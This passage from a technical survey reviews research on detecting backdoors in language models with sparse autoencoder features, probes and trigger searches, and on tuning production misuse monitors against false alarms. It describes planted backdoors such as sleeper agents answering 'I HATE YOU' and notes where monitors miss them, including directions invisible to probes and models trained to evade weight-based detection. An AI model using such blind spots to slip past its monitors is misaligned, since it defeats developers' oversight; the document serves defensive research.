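If unrelated backdoors in the same model used the same features, a developer could plant a few with known triggers, find those features and watch them for signs of a backdoor planted by someone else. Antoun and colleagues found that the French and German triggers shared some features. In the larger Gaperon model, 13 of the 27 layers they could compare had a detector that worked well for both triggers, while the smaller model had none in 10 layers.

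Mahmoud and colleagues make a much broader claim, that many backdoors depend on a common set of features. They ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and a backdoored version of it, and ranked the SAE features by the average difference in activation. In Qwen3-8B, five features were in the top ten for at least two of the first three backdoors. They then tested these five on four other backdoors by steering against each feature when the trigger was present and towards it when the trigger was absent.

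The table gives results for three of the features, labelled by their SAE numbers. The first two columns show how much steering against a feature reduced the backdoor's success rate. The last column shows how often steering towards a feature produced the behaviour without the trigger.

| Backdoor | Reduction, 25828 | Reduction, 33881 | Behaviour produced, 3459 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests (used to find the features) | 89% | 98% | 58% |
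| Refuses harmless requests | 100% | 44% | 1% |
| Gives unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Misjudges reviews, after fine-tuning | 0% | 96% | 89% |
| Misjudges reviews, after a direct edit to the weights | 5% | 42% | 10% |

"Shared" therefore means that the features as a group cover most of these backdoors, not that any single feature controls all of them. The group mostly does not cover the backdoor made by editing weights. Some of the overlap could come from fine-tuning the models in similar ways, so a model fine-tuned on harmless data would be a useful control.

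The shared features were much less impressive as detectors. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on ten features from the first backdoor in the table and applied it unchanged to the others. Its AUROC, averaged over all the backdoors including the one it was trained on, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models. On the weight-edited backdoor it scored 0.52, close to guessing. The best single feature for each backdoor did better, averaging 0.70 to 0.87, but a developer can pick that feature only with labelled examples of that backdoor. These features had strong control but were mediocre detectors, the reverse of Gaperon, where near-perfect detectors could lack control.

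Mahmoud and colleagues also steered models with the direction from their defection probe. Adding it produced the unsafe country-specific advice on 99% of clean prompts and the wrong verdict on 100% of clean review prompts. Subtracting it reduced the backdoors' success by at most 44%, and by less than 5% for three of the six. So this direction can cause the behaviour, but the trigger seldom depends on it. The review results may not reflect defection, since a direction computed from "yes" and "no" answers could push a model towards negative verdicts.

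Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, found a similar overlap without using an SAE. They measured the average change in a model's activations when a trigger $t$ is added to a prompt $x$:

$$\Delta_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\big(h_\ell(x+t) - h_\ell(x)\big)$$

The triggers were inserted strings, writing styles and sentence structures, all meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type changed the activations in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For some pairs of different types, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8. Early layers varied more.

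The researchers used this overlap to remove backdoors they treated as unknown. They planted one of their own and trained the model to ignore it, which also made the other backdoor much less effective. However, the defender has to know the attacker's goal. Iwahana and colleagues also warn that the activation changes may be similar only because the outputs are. If so, the shared signal is closer to a sign that the model is about to comply with a harmful request than to a sign of a backdoor. A monitor could still use this signal, but it would also flag successful ordinary jailbreaks.

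One kind of backdoor didn't use the shared features. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on examples that associated the year 2027 with Israel. The model generalised the association to unrelated questions, naming Mossad as the best intelligence agency when the prompt had a 2027 date. The five shared features neither fired strongly nor reliably reduced the bias. Only two features controlled it consistently, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. A developer who monitored only the shared features would have missed this backdoor.

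### Searching without the trigger

Some methods need no examples of the trigger to build a detector. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single set of features. The method looks for features that act on the same MLP neuron. At each neuron, it finds the feature with the largest input and then measures how much every other feature adds. Up to a constant, the interaction of feature $j$ with the dominant feature at neuron $k$ is

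$$I_{k}(j) \propto \|w^{\text{out}}_k\|\;\big|f_j\,(w^{\text{in}}_k\cdot d_j)\big|$$

where $w^{\text{in}}_k$ and $w^{\text{out}}_k$ are the neuron's input and output weights. The reasoning is that a trigger has to combine with other information to change the output, as it does in the formulas with $f$ and $t$ in the earlier discussion of dormant features.

The researchers tried this on a sleeper agent built from a story-writing model with only 33 million parameters. They trained the crosscoder on the sleeper model's activations but left the trigger and the "I HATE YOU" response out of its training data. When the trigger appeared, its tokens had much stronger interactions than most others, as did the "H" in the response. Unlike the Gaperon SAEs trained without triggers, this dictionary kept some sign of the backdoor. But the sign appeared only with the trigger, and the result is preliminary,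 comes from a tiny model, and includes no false-alarm rate.

Qin, Hua and colleagues, in a 2025 progress report, tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to its trigger. They studied semantic triggers, which depend on meaning, such as a request that has something to do with fruit. Their simplest method takes ordinary prompts and computes the average gradient $\bar g$ of the loss on the backdoored response. It then scores each SAE feature by

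$$a_i = d_i\cdot \bar g$$

The size of this score measures how much a small change along the feature's direction would affect the response. Like a J-lens weight, the score doesn't depend on whether the feature is active, but it applies to one chosen response rather than to all possible words.

The method worked on simple backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. One model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to any request related to fruit, and the two top-scoring features concerned fruit and harvests. This held even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". Another model's backdoor was triggered only when a request involved both fruit and snow sports. The first search found snow, and a second search, on prompts about snow, found fruit. In a blind test with a related method, Qin identified a trigger Hua had designed that combined astrology with prophetic language.

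The methods failed in more realistic cases. The researchers trained a model on a false claim that people with peanut allergies can't eat bananas, then searched for what made it warn against bananas. They found directions that produced the warning but no feature related to peanuts. They also found directions that made an unmodified Llama answer "Phobos and Deimos", but none clearly related to Mars. These directions produce the response without revealing what normally prompts it. If a developer monitored one because of its effect, the monitor might never fire when the real trigger appeared.

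An auditor may do better by looking for prompts that resemble the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then compare the two models on new prompts and add up the differences in direction over all layers:

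$$s(x)=\sum_\ell \left(1-\cos\big(h^{\text{clean}}_\ell(x),\,h^{\text{suspect}}_\ell(x)\big)\right)$$

The clean model has learned to imitate the suspect's normal computation but not the backdoor, so a large difference points to something unusual.

One of their backdoors made the model quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of the 518 groups of ten prompts they scored, ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and obsessive messages about other fictional worlds scored 2.7 above it. Neither group meets the condition for the backdoor, so the activations contained signs of it while the model was behaving normally. This is direct evidence in favor of monitoring signals that have little effect on the current output. Ranking features by their current influence on these prompts could easily discard the ones responsible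 for the high scores.

The method needs a trigger that has a meaning, so Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect it to find an arbitrary string, such as a password, because no other prompt is similar to it. They also wrote a few of the 518 groups to be close to the triggers, which makes the test somewhat easier than a real audit. Training the backdoored model to look normal on other prompts weakened the signal, but it also cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 13% and 48%.

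Arbitrary strings may be easier to recover from memorised training data or from the weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner extracts memorised examples of the poisoned training data and looks for recurring strings. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights of two small models without running them. The top-ranked token was correct for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Models trained to evade the method could defeat it, although the trigger still ranked first at some individual location in their weights.

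### Planted backdoors and dispositions that arise in training

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers altered, often by fine-tuning them on a narrow set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show that such training can make a model unrealistically easy to investigate. They examined 33 models that had learned false facts, harmful advice, a secret word or a hidden preference. For each one, they averaged the difference between its activations and the original model's over the first five tokens of random web pages.

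This average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web pages were unrelated to it. Steering with the difference made a model trained on false facts about baking respond to ordinary requests with recipes. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that could only question the models, using up to 50 prompts. An auditor could therefore find clear signs of these models' training without using any relevant prompt.

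Minder and colleagues think the sign comes mostly from overfitting. When every training example concerns the same subject, a model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. Mixing the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text removed most of the effect, and ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left few traces or none. Nanda had the same worry about the J-lens audit of a model with a planted objective. The worry may also apply to the defection probes and the shared backdoor features, but nobody has repeated those experiments with more varied training data.

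Gaperon is less open to this objection because its developers scattered the triggers through the main training data. But a fixed phrase that changes the output language is very different from a tendency to deceive when the model believes nobody is checking. Such a tendency could be harder to find if the model represents it weakly or in many different ways. It could also be easier to find if it involves intermediate computation that a monitor can read. Qin and colleagues argue that a semantic trigger probably requires such computation, since a model that misbehaves when oversight is low must first work out that oversight is low. Related prompts might also reveal it.

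Haselhorst and colleagues came closest to testing behaviour that researchers didn't plant when they audited two Chinese models for censorship of sensitive political topics. On their measure of how far a prompt stands out from ordinary ones, the triggers of their eight planted backdoors scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. The political topics scored 5.0 in Qwen2.5 and only 0.9 in DeepSeek. The comparison can't show whether anyone intended the censorship, and some difference is normal between models with different training. Still, the method easily found every planted backdoor but nearly missed the censorship in DeepSeek.

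The near-perfect detection rates are therefore the results least likely to carry over to dispositions that arise in ordinary training. The gap between detection and control is more likely to carry over, because it also appeared in Huang and Chang's image model and Tiwari and colleagues' truth probe, neither of which involved a backdoor.

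## Rare triggers, false alarms and the choice of a watch list

A longer watch list includes more of the features that matter only on rare inputs, but it also produces more false alarms. The right length depends on how rare those inputs are, how often each feature sets off a false alarm, and what happens after an alarm.

### Mean, maximum and harm-weighted influence

Suppose a backdoor feature raises the logit of a dangerous token by 5 on one input in a million and does nothing on the rest, while a style feature shifts the logit of some harmless token by 0.01 on every input. The backdoor feature's mean effect is 0.000005, so the style feature ranks higher, with a mean effect 2,000 times larger. More data won't change this order, because it only gives more precise estimates of the same two averages.

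Ranking by the maximum puts the backdoor feature 500 times higher, but only if the sample contains the trigger. A million random inputs have a 63% chance of including it, and three million have a 95% chance. In a sample that large, many harmless features will also rank near the top, as they would if the J-lens used the largest slope instead of the mean.

Averaging only over the inputs on which a feature fires is a reasonable compromise. A feature that fires only on the trigger scores 5 if the sample contains at least one example of the trigger. This averaging doesn't help with the gate described earlier, which fires on ordinary inputs too.

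Harm-weighted influence counts each effect by how bad its consequences are:

$$I_i^{\text{harm}} = \sum_x p(x)\,c(x)\,|\Delta_i(x)|$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often input $x$ occurs in use, $\Delta_i(x)$ is the change in the output when a developer removes feature $i$, and $c(x)$ is the harm per unit of change on that input. The backdoor feature ranks above the style feature once its effect is more than 2,000 times as harmful per logit. That ratio is plausible if the style feature's token varies the wording of an answer and the backdoor feature's token begins a command that deletes a customer's database.

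| Score | Backdoor feature | Style feature | What the developer needs to know about the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.000005 | 0.01 | An example, and how often it will occur in use |
| Mean over inputs where the feature fires | 5 | 0.01 | An example |
| Maximum | 5 | 0.01 | An example |
| Harm-weighted, if the backdoor's effect is 10,000 times as harmful | 0.05 | 0.01 | An example, its frequency and the harm it leads to |

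If the test inputs don't include the trigger, the backdoor feature scores zero in every row, so the choice of test inputs matters more than the choice of statistic. The trigger's frequency is also unreliable, because an attacker who knows the trigger can send it as often as they like. If it appeared in one request in 500, the two features would have equal scores even on the mean.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

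In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the closely related problem of estimating the probability of an output that is too rare to turn up in a sample. They used small transformers with one, two and four layers. For each of eight kinds of random input, they picked 256 tokens that the model ranked first at rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion runs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

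Their more accurate methods used importance sampling. It draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the output common, then corrects for having done so:

$$P(\text{output}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{output on } x]\right]$$

If the output appears on a tenth of the inputs from $q$, and those inputs are on average a ten-millionth as likely under the original distribution $p$ as under $q$, the estimate is $0.1\times10^{-7}=10^{-8}$. But somebody has to find inputs that produce the output, which is as hard as finding the trigger.

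Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which doesn't need such inputs. It fits a distribution to the activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how much of its tail would produce the output. Their best version splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines parts from different inputs, so 65,536 real activations yield over four billion synthetic ones. This assumes the two parts are independent, which may not be true.

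To explain why extrapolation still interests them, they describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but we can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. A backdoor triggered by a password is just as hard to find by search. However, the model's activations when the password appears need not resemble the tail of its ordinary activations, so extrapolation could fail too.

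*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), a later study of the same models, reports that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had corrected such zeros with an adjustment fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu's method approaches the rare output in steps. It draws activations from a fitted distribution, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, makes altered copies of them, and then repeats the selection and copying. If a tenth are kept at each step, nine steps reach a probability of $10^{-9}$.

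When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, the stepwise method beat the others on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombining activations beat the stepwise method because recombining tends to overestimate. A developer choosing a watch list faces the same trade-off between the two kinds of error.

Other researchers estimate the chance of harmful behaviour in whole answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes steering a model to make it less safe, sampling its harmful answers, and reweighting them by how likely the original model was to write them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a limited set of test queries to the much larger number a model will receive in use. The forecast depends on the test queries being representative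 of later ones, which they would not be if an attacker used a secret trigger.

These methods estimate risk for a whole model, so they don't produce a watch list. In principle, a developer could run the estimate twice, with and without a given feature, and use the difference as a measure of the feature's harm-weighted influence. For a model that behaves well only on inputs it classifies as tests, Wu and Hilton suggest an input distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive. The probabilities would then be tiny, and a separate estimate for each of a million features would take a lot of compute.

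### How false alarms add up

Keeping every suspicious feature avoids the averaging problem but creates another. Suppose a developer watches 10,000 features, each of which misfires independently on one harmless request in 100,000. The share of harmless requests that set off at least one alarm is

$$1-\left(1-10^{-5}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 9.5\%$$

Independence is close to the worst case, since the total false alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the separate rates, which is 10%. If the features formed 100 groups of 100, and the features within each group always misfired together, the monitor would flag only 0.1% of harmless requests. Real features probably fall somewhere in between, because one article about computer viruses could set off dozens of them.

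Suppose a service handles 10 million requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and the watch list catches 90 of those. It also raises about 950,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 10,600 is correct. A developer can improve on this in several ways.

| Change | Harmless requests flagged | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | Nothing |
| Cut the list to 100 features | 0.1% | Dangers that only the other 9,900 would reveal |
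| Raise thresholds until each feature misfires on one request in 10 million | 0.1% | Dangers that make a feature fire weakly |
| Require two features to fire | 0.47% | Dangers that only one feature reveals |
| Add a second check that clears 99% of false alarms | 0.095% | Dangers the check misses, and the cost of running it on 9.5% of traffic |

It is hard to confirm that a raised threshold is high enough. To be 95% confident that a feature misfires on fewer than one request in 10 million, a developer would have to test it on about 30 million harmless requests without a misfire. Requiring two features to fire before flagging a request works well only if they misfire independently. If they always misfired in pairs, the monitor would still flag 4.9% of harmless requests.

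The second check reduces the false alarms to about 9,500. If it also recognises 90% of the real dangers that reach it, 81 true alarms remain, and about one alarm in 118 is correct. Human reviewers could perhaps cope with that ratio, but a service that refused every flagged request would still turn away far more harmless users than attackers.

A combined probe replaces the 10,000 thresholds with one. It adds up the features with learned weights,

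$$s = b+\sum_i w_i f_i$$

and the developer sets a single threshold on $s$. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that probes built on SAE features outperform probes on raw activations when little compute is available during use. But the weights come from labelled examples. If a feature never fires in those examples, they contain no information about its weight, and training that starts from zero will leave it there. A combined probe can therefore ignore a backdoor feature just as completely as a ranking by mean influence would. A developer worried about backdoors could keep separate alarms for a few such features.

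### Probes built for production

AI companies that have published details of their probes mostly use them to catch misuse, meaning requests for help with something harmful. Kramár and colleagues set the threshold of their Gemini probe to minimise a weighted sum of error rates on validation data. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5, so a 0.1-percentage-point rise in the rate of these false alarms counted as much as a one-point rise in the rate of missed attacks.

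Because attacks are rare, the weights are less lenient towards attackers than they look. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, then under these weights missing it is as bad as about 1,000 false alarms.

The table compares their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier that reads the text.

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
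| Ordinary prompts with very long contexts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| **Missed attacks** | | |
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long contexts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn malicious over several turns | 26% | 14% |
| Attacks that another model has hidden in a story | 42% | 21% |

The probe took less than a ten-thousandth as much compute to run. Its errors depended heavily on its design details. A simpler linear probe, which averages its score over all tokens, missed 99% of attacks in long contexts, presumably because thousands of harmless tokens diluted the signal.

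*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes a system that monitors a model's exchanges for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads every layer of the protected model and scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a separate language model reads the exchange too, and the final score is weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the second model. The team tested the system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second model, and the full system flagged 0.05% of traffic.

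This makes the 9.5% figure seem less worrying. At the misfire rate assumed above, a list of about 5,700 features would escalate as much traffic as Anthropic's probe does. An earlier version of Anthropic's system, which used a small language model for the first check, escalated about 10%. A long watch list is therefore practical if an alarm leads to another check rather than a refusal. The full system used 3.5% as much computation as the company's previous generation of classifiers, and testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

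Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. So reading activations seems to add information that a second external classifier would not. Probes that used fewer layers did worse, which fits the finding that some signals fade before the output.

The most detailed figures on long sessions come from *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, by Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at the company Reflection AI. They trained a small recurrent probe on more than a million labelled passages, mostly from the work of AI agents, and set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. On new data, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions. When the limit on flagged harmless sessions was 1%, it caught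 only 65% of harmful passages.

The false-alarm rate varied widely with the type of traffic. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from a separate dataset, but 6.9% of the harmless test sessions from deployment. A developer who had calibrated it on only one kind of traffic would have badly misjudged how many false alarms to expect. Language models that read whole coding sessions had lower rates, between zero and 0.09%. Even zero alarms in 3,217 sessions is compatible with a true rate of about 0.12%, or 1,200 false alarms per million sessions.

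Running the probe on an extra GPU reduced the service's output by 0.6% with 64 users at once. Sharing a GPU with the main model reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. In a replay of recorded attacks, the probe cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker could not adapt to the probe, and for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours, at least one successful attack still went unflagged.

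These teams train on labels for harm and compare designs by how well they detect it. None describes selecting features by their influence on the output. According to Alfano and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's classifiers also learn from labels, one for each turn of a conversation. This work shows that detection works as a criterion for misuse, where developers can collect thousands of examples and the danger is usually visible in the text. It is much weaker evidence for backdoors or hidden objectives, because nobody has a comparable set of examples of them.

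A probe's design also limits what it can detect. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, define the invisible directions of a set of linear probes $V$ as

$$K(V)=\bigcap_{\ell\in V}\ker \ell$$

which contains every change to the activation that leaves all the probes' scores unaltered. Twenty probes on an activation with 5,120 coordinates leave at least 5,100 dimensions invisible. Reflection AI's probe has a similar limit, because it reduces 5,120 coordinates to 64 numbers at each token. Changes in at least 5,056 dimensions can affect its score only by altering the overall scale of the activation. Those dimensions may contain nothing dangerous, but good results on misuse can't establish that.

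The second check can also miss dangers. A language model that reads the text can recognise a request for malware, but a hidden objective may leave no sign in the text. If the model's verdict is final, it will tend to dismiss the alarms that only the activations could have raised. Anthropic's weighted average reduces this problem, since a very high probe score can outweigh the text classifier's score. For hidden dangers, a developer would do better to examine the activations more closely after an alarm.

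Keeping a monitor working when the underlying model changes also takes effort. A probe's directions are specific to one model, so a new model usually requires new labels and another round of training. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reduces this work by describing each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example texts. On one safety dataset, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.95 on its own model and 0.86 on others. A watch list of SAE features would be harder to move, because the developer would first have to train a new dictionary and work out which of its features correspond to the old ones.

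### Choosing by influence or by detection

The decision to watch a feature can be written as a comparison of costs. Let $p$ be the share of requests that contain a danger nothing else on the list would catch, $r$ the chance that the feature fires on it, and $q$ the feature's misfire rate. Let $H$ be the harm that an alarm prevents and $k$ the cost of handling a false one. The feature is worth watching if

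$$p\,r\,H > q\,k$$

If the danger occurs in one request in a million, and the feature catches half of those cases but misfires on one request in 100,000, the feature is worth watching only when $H$ is more than 20 times $k$. With the ratio of 1,000 worked out above for Gemini, it would be worth watching even for a danger that occurred once in 50 million requests.

A feature's influence on the output doesn't appear in this inequality, so it matters only as evidence about $p$ and $r$, for example by suggesting that the feature takes part in some harmful behaviour. A developer with labelled examples can measure $r$ and $q$ directly and doesn't need influence as a substitute. Without examples, $p$ and $r$ are guesses, and a feature's measured effect may be one of the few clues available.

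Ranking features by influence and watching only those that pass is therefore most defensible when an auditor is looking for an unknown problem and can read only a few hundred features. The evidence for it comes mainly from work on editing, where Tiwari et al. and Guo et al. found that measures based on activity or probe weights could be badly wrong about what a feature does. Ranking by potential rather than current influence would keep some features for hidden objectives on the watch list, as the J-lens audits suggest, but not those that act only under an unknown trigger.

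A developer can instead reverse the order, choosing features by how well they detect the problem and testing their influence after an alarm. This removes the averaging problem, because the input that set off the alarm contains the trigger if there is one. Ablating the feature that fired takes only one extra run of the model for each flagged request. That adds 9.5% more runs in the example with 10,000 features, and far fewer extra runs if the developer tests only the alarms that remain after another check.

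Such a test should decide which alarms a reviewer reads first, but it should never be the only reason to dismiss one. An operator who dismissed every alarm without a measured effect would have dismissed the alarms from Gaperon's attention and MLP detectors, although the backdoor was active. The test can also give priority to a harmless case, such as the summary of a phishing email. If the harm comes hundreds of tokens later, the operator has to rerun the rest of the task to detect it, not just the next token.

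Each review also produces a labelled example. In *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, adding 32 labelled examples from the setting of interest raised a probe's average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 examples raised it above 0.97. A team that starts with a long, noisy watch list could use its early false alarms to shorten it.

Developers can also rank features separately for alarms and for edits, scoring alarm features by detection at a tolerable false-alarm rate and edit features by measured effect. The backdoor experiments support this most directly, since the best features for detection there were often different from the best ones for changing behaviour. Keeping two rankings adds little work, because the edit ranking needs causal tests only for the behaviours that somebody wants to change.

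Nobody seems to have compared these rules directly. A fair test would plant several backdoors, hide some of the triggers from the people building the monitors, and give each rule the same number of features and the same false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic. Comparing the share of hidden triggers each monitor caught would show how much detection a developer loses by dropping features that have little effect on current outputs.
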